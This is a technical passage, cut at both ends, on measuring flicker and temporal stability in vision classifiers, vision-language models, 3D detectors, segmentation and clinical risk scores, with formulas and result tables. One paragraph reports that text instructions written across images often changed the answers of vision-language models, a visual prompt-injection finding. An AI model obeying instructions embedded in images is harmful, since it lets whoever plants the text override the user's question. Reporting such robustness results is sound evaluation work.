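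*Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) measured how often a classifier that is right about one frame is also right about a nearby one. Shankar and colleagues report that the best classifiers in that study lost only about 3% of their accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. This drop is much smaller than the one Shankar and colleagues found, mainly because the 2019 study averaged over neighbouring frames instead of taking the worst one.

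Gu and colleagues' results suggest that testers without suitable video can use small translations or changes in colour saturation instead, but that Gaussian noise is a poor substitute. Across 24 trained models, stability on video correlated closely with stability under small translations (0.97) and saturation changes (0.96), but less with stability under noise (0.65) and not at all with stability under pixelation (−0.1).

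### How the worst neighbour can mislead

Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of frames and its errors are independent. The probability that it is right on all of 20 neighbours is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so its worst-neighbour accuracy is 31 points below its ordinary accuracy. Its flip probability between adjacent frames is only about 4%, so a reader who sees only the 31-point drop may think the classifier is far worse than it is. The drop also depends on the number of neighbours. With five, the classifier would be right on all of them 90% of the time.

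Errors on real video are far from independent. If the ResNet-152's errors had been independent, its 84.8% accuracy would mean labelling all 20 neighbouring frames correctly only about 4% of the time, but it did so 70.2% of the time. It was usually right or wrong about a whole scene, so most of its errors were persistent mistakes rather than flicker.

A small drop can also come from a bad classifier. Shankar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to minimise its error on the worst neighbour. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust dropped by 6.4 points, compared with 15.1 for the same network after normal training on video frames. But its ordinary accuracy was only 36.2%, compared with 80.8% for the normally trained network. Worst-neighbour accuracy was about the same share of ordinary accuracy for both, at 82% and 81% respectively, so the first network's drop was smaller mostly because it had less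 accuracy to lose. This ratio is worth reporting next to the drop.

### Scores of newer models

Newer classifiers flip less on ImageNet-P than those from 2019. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) tested dozens of models against the same AlexNet baseline. ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, scored 22.2, and the best model, a vision transformer called BEiTv2-L, scored 14.5. If BEiTv2-L improved on AlexNet equally for every perturbation, it would flip on about 2% of comparisons. Training matters as well as design. The survey's ResNet-50 scored 48.1, compared with 58.0 for the 2019 ResNet-50, and was also more accurate.

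CLIP, a model from OpenAI that learned to match images with text from the web, did well on real video but less well on artificially altered images. Shankar and colleagues tested its largest version without any training on ImageNet labels. Its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 89.2% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and from 95.2% to 88.5% on YTBB-Robust. It kept 94% of its accuracy on the first set, compared with 83% for the ResNet-152. But Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, found that smaller versions of CLIP were on average less robust than comparable networks trained on ImageNet. They tested both on three collections of artificially altered images, including ImageNet-P.

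Model size may account for part of this contrast. Another possible reason is that CLIP had already seen some of the test images. Wang, Jia and colleagues found overlaps between its training data and the test sets of natural images, and conclude that these may explain part of its good results there. CLIP's original paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), doesn't settle the matter, because it averages ordinary and worst-neighbour accuracy for the two video sets. Accuracies of 95.3% and 89.2% average to about 92.3%, the same as for a model that scores 92.3% on both and doesn't flicker.

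Compressing a model can undo gains in stability. *Prune-and-Merge* (2026) presents a way to reduce the computation vision transformers need by discarding some of the tokens (small patches) they divide an image into. The full ViT-Base model changed its label for 4.7% of images after a rotation and for 1.1% after mirroring. When it kept only a quarter of its tokens, these figures rose to 45% and 35%. When it kept 90%, they hardly differed from the full model's. A stability result for a full model is therefore a poor guide to how stable a heavily compressed version will be on a phone or in a car.

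Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, still change their answers after tiny changes to the image. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly identifies two monarch butterflies in a picture, then answers "no" when the picture moves two pixels to the left. The study tested each image with 27 perturbations, such as shifts, crops and rotations. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on Qwen3-VL-2B. The table gives their results for sideways or other small shifts only.

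| Model | Shifted images with a changed answer | Images with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% |

The right-hand column is an any-flip share, measured across altered copies of each image instead of repeated runs. Over all 27 perturbations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer for 7% of the copies and at least once for 36% of the images. If the flips had been independent, at least 86% of the images would have had a flip, so some images are much more fragile than others. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that models are more often wrong about the fragile ones.

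Totals over all perturbations can exaggerate flicker, because some perturbations are not harmless. Both studies include images with text written across them. When the text was an instruction to give a certain answer, Qwen3-VL-2B changed its answer 19.2% of the time, compared with 4.3% for empty boxes in the same places. GPT-4o changed its answer at least once for 92% of the images with such text. This is a serious weakness, but closer to an attack than to flicker. Rotating an image by 30 degrees can also change the correct answer to a question such as whether a squirrel is climbing up.

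The evidence on model size is mixed. Wani and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more stable. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' test, however, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL changed answers on 52% of images and the 7-billion version on 36%.

Many flips correct an error. In Wani and colleagues' test, shifting the image turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones, so accuracy barely changed. This is a problem for methods that restore the original answer. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) describes one such method, for flips caused by blur, exposure changes and image compression. It finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies flips and dampens that pattern. Because it steers the model toward its answer to the unaltered image, it can make a wrong answer more stable.

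### Ten errors in a hundred frames

The order of errors can matter as much as their number. Suppose two classifiers each label 100 frames of the same object and each gets ten wrong, always with the same wrong label. The first mislabels frames 41 to 50, while the second mislabels every tenth frame from 5 to 95.

| | One block | Isolated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Flips | 2 | 20 |
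| Flip probability over 99 adjacent pairs | 2% | 20% |
| Worst-neighbour accuracy, with every frame as an anchor and *k* = 10 | 70% | 0% |
| Wrong frames after a majority vote over five frames | 10 | 0 |
| Frames on which the correct label has lasted at least ten frames | 72 | 0 |

The classifier with the block of errors scores better on both stability measures, but which classifier is better depends on how the rest of the system uses the labels. If the system takes a majority vote over five frames (the current one, two before and two after), every isolated error disappears and the whole block remains. The block is then clearly worse, because at 30 frames per second the object has the wrong label for a third of a second. The vote also delays each label by two frames.

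If the system discards an object's history whenever the label changes, as Uber's software did in Tempe, the isolated errors are worse than the block. If it needs ten frames with an unchanged label to predict where the object is going, it can never do so with the isolated errors, because the longest unbroken run is nine frames. With the block, it has a correct label and enough history on 72 frames. A tester who knows how the system uses the labels can apply that rule to the recorded sequence and count the resulting failures. For a tester who doesn't, the lengths of the runs of wrong labels are more informative than the number of flips alone.

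### Dependence on frame rate

The number of flips per frame also depends on the camera's frame rate. If a label changes twice a second, about 3% of adjacent pairs contain a flip at 60 frames per second, and 20% do at 10 frames per second. Counting flips per second avoids this problem here, but not when each frame's error is independent. In that case, the share of pairs with a flip is the same at any frame rate, but the number of flips per second increases with the frame rate. Results are therefore hard to interpret without the frame rate, and comparing two classifiers requires testing them at the same rate.

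Worst-neighbour accuracy has the same weakness because it measures the distance between neighbours in frames rather than seconds. The source videos for ImageNet-Vid-Robust run at 9 to 59 frames per second, so ten frames cover 1.1 seconds at the slowest rate and 0.17 seconds at the fastest. Gu and colleagues found that a classifier's predictions for two frames agree less as the time between them grows. Human review removes many of the pairs that have changed too much, but it does not make the intervals equal. The frames in ImageNet-P are not spaced in time, so the size of each step matters instead of the frame rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest comparing frames two steps apart for a harder test, but its scores are not comparable with the standard ones.

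## Measuring flicker in object detection and segmentation

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and labels the object. A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. Both can be unstable in ways that comparing class labels won't reveal. For example, a detector may label a pedestrian correctly whenever it detects her, but still miss her in one frame, move her box or change its size.

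Small changes in a box matter because other software uses the box in its calculations. A driver-assistance system can estimate the time to a collision from how fast the box around the car ahead is growing. If a correctly drawn box is 100 pixels wide and grows by 2 pixels in a tenth of a second, the estimate is 100 pixels divided by 20 pixels per second, or 5 seconds. If the detector draws the box 2 pixels too wide in the second frame, the estimate falls to 2.5 seconds. If it draws the box 2 pixels too narrow, the car does not seem to be approaching.

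Such errors barely change the usual accuracy measure, *mean average precision* (mAP). mAP counts a box as correct if its *intersection over union* (IoU) with the true box is above a threshold, such as 0.5. The IoU is the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box that is 2 pixels too wide in this example still has an IoU of 0.98. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (Shan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar problem in models that map the road as a car drives along it. Their mAP scores sometimes conflict with human judgement because mAP is calculated from each frame separately.

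### Missing, shifting and resizing boxes

Zhang and Wang (2016), in *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking*, split a detector's instability into three errors. They first pair the detections with the labelled objects in each frame, choosing the pairing with the greatest overlap. Suppose there are *N* objects, and object *k* is in view for *tₖ* frames and changes *fₖ* times between detected and missed. The *fragment error* is

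$$E_F=\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{f_1}{t_1-1}+\dots+\frac{f_N}{t_N-1}\right).$$

This is the flip probability between adjacent frames, applied to whether the detector finds the object instead of what it calls it. The *centre-position error* and the *scale-and-ratio error* are

$$E_C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(\sigma_x^k+\sigma_y^k\right)\quad\text{and}\quad E_R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(\sigma_s^k+\sigma_r^k\right).$$

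Each σ is the standard deviation of one quantity over the frames of one object. For *x*, the quantity is the horizontal distance between the predicted and true centres divided by the true width, and for *y* it is the vertical distance divided by the true height. For *s*, it is the square root of the ratio of predicted to true area, and for *r* it is the predicted width-to-height ratio divided by the true one. A more stable detector has a lower total, $E_F+E_C+E_R$. Zhang and Wang average this total over many overlap and confidence thresholds, so the result does not depend on one setting.

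The table applies the fragment error and the horizontal part of the centre-position error to a pedestrian who is in view for 31 frames.

| What the detector does | Fragment error | Horizontal centre error |
|---|---|---|
| Always draws the box 10% of its width too far left | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates between 10% too far left and 10% too far right | 0 | 0.1 |
| Stays 10% too far left for half the time, then 10% too far right | 0 | 0.1 |
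| Misses three separate frames | 0.2 | 0 |
| Misses three frames in a row | 0.07 | 0 |
| Never finds the pedestrian | 0 | None |

A constant offset doesn't affect the score, which is deliberate, because accuracy measures already penalise it. But a standard deviation ignores the order of the frames, so a box that jumps at every frame can get the same score as one that jumps once, even though constant jumping is far worse for software that estimates speed. A pedestrian whom the detector never finds gets a perfect fragment error, so the measure should be reported with an accuracy figure. Zhang and Wang also leave out detections that match no real object, so a falsely detected pedestrian can flicker in front of the car without affecting the score.

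They tested two detectors with eight kinds of processing on 16 videos and found that accuracy had a relatively low correlation with all three errors. No method was best at both accuracy and stability. Averaging overlapping boxes, instead of keeping only the most confident one, improved both. Copying detections into neighbouring frames mostly helped accuracy and the fragment error, while a simple tracker mostly steadied the boxes. The best combination reduced the total stability error by 8–15%. The detectors are now old, but the three errors still describe how a box can flicker.

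### The Stability Index

Self-driving cars need boxes in three dimensions. A 3D detector gives each object a confidence score and a box with a centre, a length, a width, a height and a heading. Adding up the changes in these quantities would mix metres with degrees. It would also treat a shift of 30 cm as equally serious for a pedestrian and a lorry. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, avoid both problems by converting changes in the box into overlaps. Their *Stability Index* (SI) takes four steps:

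1. Match each labelled object with one prediction in every frame, then compare the predictions for the same object at two moments half a second apart.
2. Remove the object's real movement. Express each predicted box relative to its own true box, then redraw both around a common *pivot box*. Each dimension of the pivot box is the geometric mean of the two true dimensions, so its length is $\sqrt{l_1 l_2}$.
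3. Compare position, size, heading and confidence separately.
4. Combine the four results.

The pivot box makes the result the same whichever frame comes first. Comparing the components separately prevents their errors from offsetting one another. In a comparison of complete boxes, a worse heading can sometimes increase the overlap by making up for a shifted centre.

| Component | What it compares |
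|---|---|
| Localisation, SIₗ | IoU of two boxes with the predicted centres but the pivot's size and heading |
| Extent, SIₑ | IoU of two boxes with the predicted sizes but the pivot's centre and heading |
| Heading, SIₕ | IoU of two boxes with the predicted headings but the pivot's centre and size, or 0 if the headings differ by 45° or more |
| Confidence, SI_c | One minus the change in confidence, as a share of the detector's usual range of confidence (from the 1st to the 99th percentile), with a minimum of 0 |

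The formula is

$$SI = SI_c\times\frac{SI_l+SI_e+SI_h}{3}.$$

Suppose a car is 4 m long, 2 m wide and 1.5 m high. The detector first predicts the box exactly, with a confidence of 0.9. Half a second later, it places the box's centre 0.4 m too far forward, makes the box 4.4 m long and rotates it by 10°, with a confidence of 0.7. The detector's confidence usually ranges from 0.1 to 0.9.

- The shifted boxes share 3.6 m of a combined length of 4.4 m, so SIₗ is 0.82.
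- The shorter box fits inside the longer one, so SIₑ is 4/4.4, or 0.91.
- Two rectangles of 4 m by 2 m at an angle of 10° have an IoU of 0.83, so SIₕ is 0.83.
- Confidence has changed by 0.2 out of 0.8, so SI_c is 0.75.

The three box components average 0.85, and multiplying that average by 0.75 gives an SI of 0.64. If the detector had made the same errors at both moments, with the same confidence, the SI would have been 1.

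In this example, the drop in confidence lowers the index more than the three errors in the box do together. The drop's effect on the road depends on the software that uses the detections. If that software keeps every object with a confidence above 0.5, it keeps the car both times. A tester should therefore report the four components as well as the total.

If the detector misses a labelled object at either moment, the SI for that pair is 0. At ten frames per second, an object in view for 5 seconds has 50 frames and 45 pairs. Missing the object in one frame in the middle gives two pairs an SI of 0, so the object's average cannot exceed 0.96. Like Zhang and Wang's error measures, the index covers only labelled objects, so it ignores detections of objects that aren't there.

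### Accuracy and stability on Waymo's data

Wang and colleagues tested 11 detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains recordings from self-driving cars. They measured accuracy with mAPH, a version of mAP that accounts for heading. The table shows five results for vehicles, with both measures in per cent.

| Detector | Accuracy (mAPH) | Stability Index |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 72.60 | 81.37 |
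| CenterPoint | 73.73 | 80.52 |
| PV R-CNN | 75.92 | 83.73 |
| DSVT | 78.82 | 84.90 |
| TransFusion | 79.00 | 82.32 |

In Wang and colleagues' results, the more accurate detectors were usually more stable. Across all 11 detectors, the correlation between accuracy and stability is 0.83 for vehicles and 0.90 for pedestrians. The correlation for vehicles rises to 0.96 without TransFusion, the only detector that also uses camera images. Wang and colleagues nevertheless see "no evident correlation", pointing out that TransFusion was the most accurate detector but only moderately stable, and that CenterPoint was the least stable although three others were less accurate.

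The scoring rules may explain part of this correlation. A missed object gets an SI of 0, so a detector that finds more objects scores higher on both measures. Zhang and Wang's fragment error counts an object that the detector never finds as perfectly stable, which may be one reason they found a weaker relationship.

A single detector's stability also varies with distance. For a detector that combines 16 frames, the index was 95.5 for objects within 30 m and 83.2 for objects beyond 50 m. An overall average can therefore hide most of the flicker at long range, and averages from tests with different mixes of near and far objects are not comparable.

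### Training for consistency

To make detectors more stable, Wang and colleagues added a penalty during training. Their method takes two frames from nearby moments and randomly flips, rotates and rescales each one. It then undoes these changes in the detector's predictions and measures the error in each prediction. The penalty is on the difference between the two errors for the same object, so the detector learns to make similar errors each time.

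They applied this to CenterPoint for five extra passes through the training data. They also ran the extra training without the penalty, as a control.

| CenterPoint | Vehicle accuracy | Vehicle SI | Pedestrian accuracy | Pedestrian SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.73 | 80.52 | 69.50 | 68.40 |
| Extra training, no penalty | 73.70 | 80.93 | 69.55 | 68.35 |
| Penalty, two versions of the same frame | 75.57 | 85.42 | 70.18 | 71.87 |
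| Penalty, frames up to 16 apart | 74.54 | 86.00 | 67.82 | 73.14 |

The vehicle index rose from 80.52 to 86.00, and extra training alone accounted for only 0.41 points of the rise in the control. Comparing two altered versions of the same frame gave 85.42, so most of the remaining gain did not require frames from different moments. Penalizing only changes in confidence gave 84.04, so the training steadied the confidence scores more than the boxes.

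Comparing more distant frames made CenterPoint slightly more stable but less accurate. With frames up to 16 apart, pedestrian accuracy fell below that of the original model. CenterPoint's vehicle index of 86.00 is higher than any score in the comparison of 11 detectors, but its vehicle accuracy is still more than four points below DSVT's.

The gain was smaller for DSVT, which was a better detector to begin with. Its index rose from 84.90 to 85.81. Giving a detector several successive laser scans at once can improve both accuracy and stability. With four scans instead of one, a version of PV R-CNN improved from 78.33 to 80.51 in accuracy and from 85.17 to 87.50 in stability. Using more scans requires more computation every time the detector runs, whereas the consistency penalty adds computation only during training.

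### Flicker in segmentation

For segmentation, the simplest measure is the share of pixels whose label changes from one frame to the next, but if the camera moves, many of those changes are correct. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) reports that 16–29% of pixels in drone video changed label between consecutive sampled frames, depending on the model. In five scenes, the researchers used depth measurements and the camera's position to compare the same physical points instead of the same pixels. One model's average flicker fell only from 30.3% to 26.2%, so the camera's movement explained only a small part of the flicker.

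*Video consistency* (mVC) uses labelled video to account for movement. Miao and colleagues introduced it for segmentation in 2021, and *Unified Video Dense Prediction from Disjoint Data* (Sun, Oh and colleagues, 2026) extends it to other outputs. For a window of *t* frames, the tester selects the pixels whose true class stays the same throughout. The score, mVC-*t*, is the share of those pixels whose predicted class also stays the same. If 800 pixels keep their true class for four frames and 720 of them also keep their predicted class, the model's mVC-4 for that window is 90%.

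As Sun and colleagues describe mVC-*t*, a label counts as consistent if it stays the same, even if it is wrong. One minus mVC-*t* is the share of labels that change at least once across a window of frames, so the score depends on the window's length.

Sun and colleagues needed a broader definition because their model, UniD, estimates several properties of each pixel, some of which are continuous quantities.

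| Output | When a pixel counts as stable |
|---|---|
| Class | The label is the same in every frame. |
| Object boundary | After a fixed threshold, the answer (boundary or not) is the same in every frame. |
| Surface normal (the direction a surface faces) | The direction changes by less than about 5.6° between consecutive frames. |
| Albedo (the surface's own colour) and shading (how light falls on it) | The value changes by less than 0.1 between consecutive frames, on a scale from 0 to 1. |

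UniD's score for surface normals was 84.7% over four frames and 75.8% over 16. A comparison model with a frozen image network, DINOv3-H, scored 78.2% and 62.2%. The gap between the models is more than twice as large over the longer window, so results for one window length are a poor predictor of results for another.

The thresholds for continuous outputs allow slow drift. An estimated direction that turns 5° at every step counts as stable under this definition, even though it turns 75° over 16 frames. A tester who cares about drift should also compare the first frame with the last.

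Sun and colleagues also tested what makes UniD stable. Without video training or memory of past frames, its mVC-4 for classes was 85.9%. Letting the same model use 16 past frames raised this to 89.1%, while training on video without that memory raised it only to 86.5%. Using both gave 90.3%. Much of the improvement therefore came from the memory, so testing the model on isolated frames would not predict how steady it is in use.

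### Small objects in whole-frame scores

Suppose a pedestrian covers 1% of a picture and disappears from the segmentation in every second frame, while everything else stays the same. Only 1% of pixels change, so a score averaged over the whole frame is still 99%, even though the pedestrian's fragment error is 1, the worst possible value.

*PROVE* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this problem in video editing, where software removes an object and fills in the background. Two common measures of flicker compare whole frames. Li and colleagues deliberately damaged good edited videos by dropping frames or replacing them with frames from distant moments. As they damaged more frames, the scores on both measures barely changed and sometimes even improved.

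Li and colleagues' measure, RC-T, covers only the part of the picture that the software has filled in. It crops two adjacent frames around that area, extracts visual features with an image model and compares them in small windows. Its score worsened steadily as the artificial damage increased. Li and colleagues did not check RC-T against human rankings, because people find subtle flicker hard to rank reliably. The experiment shows that the measure responds to large, artificial faults, but not how well it would rank two models with natural flicker. The same method can test any flicker measure by inserting a known fault into a small area and checking whether the score changes.

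Driving systems have a similar problem, because most of the space around a car is road, buildings and other things that stay put. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation*, studied models that divide this space into small cubes and predict what fills each one. In one example, a pedestrian partly hidden by a tree vanishes from SurroundOcc's output for a frame. The researchers score static and moving objects separately, and SurroundOcc got 91.7 out of 100 for static objects but 58.3 for moving ones. Part of that gap may come from real movement, since the formula compares the labels at the same coordinates in consecutive frames.

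Yu and colleagues warn that any procedure that makes the output change less can raise these scores, even if it damages accuracy. Their own add-on, OccLinker, uses past frames to correct the current prediction. On moving objects, which matter most in traffic, it raised SurroundOcc's score from 58.3 to 60.6, while accuracy fell slightly, from 18.4% to 18.3%.

### Checks that need no labels

Zhang and Wang's errors, the Stability Index and video consistency all require labelled video, which is expensive and covers only a small part of the input a system receives in use. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) instead propose short programs that check for implausible outputs. Each program, called a *model assertion*, takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a number for how serious a suspected error is, with 0 meaning no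 suspected error.

The flicker rule uses a time threshold, *T*. In any period of *T* seconds, an object may appear or disappear once, but not both. A car that appears, vanishes and reappears within *T* seconds breaks the rule, but one that enters the picture and stays does not. To track the same car over time, the program gives each new box an identifier and keeps it for as long as the box persists.

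The right threshold depends on what the model is classifying. Kang and colleagues suggest one second for television footage and 30 seconds for software that distinguishes walking from cycling. They also used 30 seconds for a model that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in heart recordings. European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a diagnosis, so a classification that changes and then changes back within that time is suspect.

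To find out how often the alarms were right, Kang and colleagues checked 50 random alarms from each rule by hand.

| Rule | What sets it off | Alarms with a real model error |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | A vehicle vanishes and returns too quickly. | 96% |
| Appear | A vehicle is present too briefly. | 88% |
| Overlap | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily. | 100% |
| Sensor agreement | The laser and camera detections don't match. | 98% |
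| Heart rhythm | The classification changes and changes back within 30 seconds. | 100% |

With only 50 alarms per rule, a rule with a perfect result could still have a true precision of about 94%. The figures also don't show how many errors the rules missed. A detector that never finds a parked car, or always calls it a lorry, sets off no flicker alarm. But such rules can catch an imaginary object that comes and goes, which measures based on labelled objects leave out.

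The rules also caught errors that a check of the model's confidence would have missed. In the traffic video, they found errors up to the 94th percentile of confidence among all boxes. A missing box has no confidence score, so for the flicker rule Kang and colleagues used the average confidence of the boxes before and after the gap. A high value therefore means that the detector had high confidence in the car's presence in the neighbouring frames, not in its absence in between.

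The same rules can supply training data. When a box is missing for a moment, the program can estimate its position from the frames on either side. Kang and colleagues retrained a traffic detector on 1,000 frames with such automatic corrections, 750 of which had triggered the flicker rule, and the detector's mAP rose from 34.4 to 49.9. A modern video model would probably gain less, because the original detector had learned from still photographs and had a lot of room to improve. The rule is also a weaker test after such training, because the developer has optimised the model to satisfy it.

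A flicker rule needs frequent frames. Kang and colleagues could not use their rule on a driving dataset with only two frames per second, because a car can disappear and return in the half second between frames. The rule can also raise a false alarm when a car passes behind a post, because the detector correctly stops detecting the car while it is hidden.

### Testing before or after the tracker

Most driving systems run detections through a *tracker* before acting on them. The tracker links the boxes of one object across frames, estimates the object's speed and often fills short gaps or smooths the box. Wang and colleagues argue that a good tracker will hide the detector's instability. In Zhang and Wang's experiment, averaging each detected box with the position from a simple tracker steadied the boxes with little effect on accuracy.

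Instability that a tracker hides can reappear when conditions get worse. Suppose a tracker keeps an object through up to three missed frames in a row, and the detector misses each frame with probability 0.1, independently. The chance that it misses four particular consecutive frames is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, so the tracker rarely loses the object. If rain triples the probability of a miss to 0.3, that chance becomes 81 times as high, at 0.3⁴, or 81 in 10,000. In dry weather, a test of the whole system would show almost no flicker, while a test of the detector alone would show a change between detected and missed in 18% of adjacent pairs of frames.

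Testing the detector alone also helps locate a fault, and the result remains useful if the developer replaces the tracker. But the detector's flicker doesn't determine what the car will do. Wang and colleagues show a case in which flickering boxes led a tracker to link the wrong detections and calculate an abnormal speed. In another, a shaking box around a stationary vehicle led to a forecast that the vehicle would merge into traffic. Uber's software in Tempe discarded the object's history when its label changed, which made the label changes more harmful. Only a test of the whole system can show whether later stages correct an unstable detection or make it worse.

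Multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA), a standard tracking score, can't replace either test. It counts missed objects, false detections and mistaken identities, but not a box that shakes while the tracker follows the right object. Wang and colleagues ran ten detectors with the same tracker. Their figures for vehicles show a correlation of 0.95 between MOTA and the Stability Index, although the researchers reported seeing no clear one. More stable detectors tended to produce better tracking, but they were also more accurate, so the comparison doesn't show how much stability itself contributed.

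*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition on computers inside vehicles, tests the whole system, scoring labels after smoothing so that the results reflect what the vehicle would use. This approach can hide flicker in two ways. To save computation, the system runs its models only on some frames and copies the latest boxes and labels into the rest. Copied labels cannot flicker, so if the tester counts those frames, running the models less often makes the system look more stable. The consistency score also leaves out tracks shorter than five frames, to exclude brief detections. If detection of a sign flickers so badly that the tracker keeps restarting, the resulting fragments may all be too short to count.

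A tester who records both the raw detections and the tracker's output during the same drive can run both tests. They can then count the gaps the tracker filled and see how many were close to the longest it can fill. Smoothing also delays the response to real changes, so the recording should include objects that actually appear suddenly.

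## Measuring risk scores that are updated over time

A risk model scores the same patient, loan or customer again each time new data arrive. Its users look at the latest score and how much it has changed. If the score changes for no reason, they may act too early or reverse a recent decision. Teinemaa and colleagues give two examples from finance. A lender may send a debt to a collection agency when waiting a little longer would have brought in more money, and a bank that suspects fraud may repeatedly block and unblock a customer's credit.

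### Three measures

The simplest measure is the number of times the score crosses the alert threshold, which is the number of flips in the alert. Teinemaa and colleagues instead use the *mean absolute step*, the average size of the change from one score to the next in either direction. For a case with the scores $\hat y_1$ to $\hat y_T$, the step is

$$d=\frac{|\hat y_2-\hat y_1|+\dots+|\hat y_T-\hat y_{T-1}|}{T-1}.$$

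If *n* cases have the steps $d_1$ to $d_n$, their temporal stability is

$$TS=1-\frac{d_1+\dots+d_n}{n}.$$

Averaging within each case first keeps long cases from dominating the result.

Neither measure takes account of how quickly a score moves. Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, therefore divide each change by the time it took. Their *local rate of change*, $L_c$, is the average result over all pairs of moments no more than *c* apart:

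$$L_c=\underset{0<u-t\le c}{\text{mean}}\ \frac{|r(u)-r(t)|}{u-t}.$$

Here *t* and *u* are the earlier and later moments of a pair, and $r(t)$ is the score based on all data up to time *t*. They set *c* to ten minutes after consulting clinicians, who considered abrupt swings within that time implausible.

The table applies the three measures to two short series of scores.

| | 0.48, 0.52, 0.49, 0.53 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 |
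|---|---|---|
| Flips at a threshold of 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Flips at a threshold of 0.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean absolute step | 0.037 | 0.35 |
| Local rate, one score every 5 minutes | 0.29 per hour | 2.5 per hour |
| Local rate, one score every minute | 1.4 per hour | 11.7 per hour |

With an alert threshold of 0.5, the first series is worse for staff who see only alerts, because the alert switches on, off and on again. A doctor who saw only the scores would hardly notice a change. The second series never triggers the alert, but it is worse for staff who see the scores, because the patient's risk seems to more than quadruple, fall back and quadruple again.

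The mean absolute step equals the probability of a flip between successive scores, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For example, a step from 0.10 to 0.45 causes a flip at every threshold between those values, which is 35% of the range. Testers should count flips at the threshold in use if they know it, and can otherwise use the mean absolute step.

Steps are only comparable between models that use the same scale. If all of a model's scores are compressed from the range 0 to 1 into the range 0.45 to 0.55, its steps become ten times smaller, but its flips at 0.5 stay the same. Teinemaa and colleagues therefore adjusted every model's scores with Platt scaling, which brings them closer to real probabilities without changing their order.

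They also considered counting only the steps that move away from the true outcome, but rejected the idea because it penalizes models that are right from the start. If the true outcome is 1, a model that starts at 1 can only move away from it, so even a dip to 0.99 counts against the model. A model that starts at 0 and climbs to 0.95 in large jumps would get a perfect score.

None of the three measures distinguishes a justified change from an unjustified one, as both research groups acknowledge. Even frequent crossings can carry information. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, a 2026 study, shows one patient, chosen as an illustration, whose score crossed the lower of two alert thresholds more and more often as a transfer to intensive care approached. A flip count would have included each crossing as a fault. A partial remedy is to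 report separate figures for updates that brought a new laboratory result or treatment and updates that brought only routine readings. Large steps in the second group are more suspicious.

### Accuracy and stability in CAREBench

Keoliya and colleagues used their measure in CAREBench, a benchmark with six tasks from three collections of hospital records. Two tasks are to predict dangerously high potassium and dangerously low glucose within the next hour. Two use emergency-department records to predict sepsis and decompensation (a newly fast heartbeat, low blood pressure or lack of oxygen) within the next 90 minutes. The last two are to predict transfer to intensive care within six hours and death in hospital within twelve.

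They compared six models:

- XGBoost and a random forest, which combine many decision trees, worked from summary statistics of the 30 most common measurements.
- Mamba and GPT-2, two small neural networks, read the sequence of records directly.
- A second version of GPT-2 first predicted the patient's next records and then derived the risk from them.
- Qwen3-32B, a language model from April 2025, received the record as text and wrote down a risk between 0 and 1. This was a *zero-shot* test, which means that the model had no training on the task.

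To test stability, the researchers added or removed measurements at the end of each record and had the model score every version. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a patient who has the event gets a higher score than one who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Each cell of the table gives the AUROC followed by the local rate of change. A good model has a high AUROC and a low rate of change.

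| Task | XGBoost | Random forest | Mamba | GPT-2 | GPT-2, predicting records | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High potassium | 0.62 / 0.018 | 0.65 / 0.009 | 0.77 / 0.017 | 0.81 / 0.022 | 0.78 / 0.001 | 0.72 / 0.282 |
| Low glucose | 0.75 / 0.015 | 0.78 / 0.007 | 0.75 / 0.023 | 0.73 / 0.027 | 0.79 / 0.001 | 0.77 / 0.250 |
| Decompensation | 0.69 / 0.045 | 0.68 / 0.026 | 0.70 / 0.080 | 0.70 / 0.018 | 0.65 / 0.103 | 0.55 / 0.156 |
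| Sepsis | 0.69 / 0.049 | 0.69 / 0.020 | 0.61 / 0.042 | 0.66 / 0.015 | 0.66 / 0.0001 | 0.62 / 0.138 |
| Intensive care | 0.89 / 0.0006 | 0.87 / 0.019 | 0.87 / 0.062 | 0.89 / 0.063 | 0.86 / 0.0001 | 0.75 / 0.164 |
| Death | 0.81 / 0.010 | 0.81 / 0.020 | 0.79 / 0.028 | 0.76 / 0.032 | 0.71 / 0.0001 | 0.86 / 0.304 |

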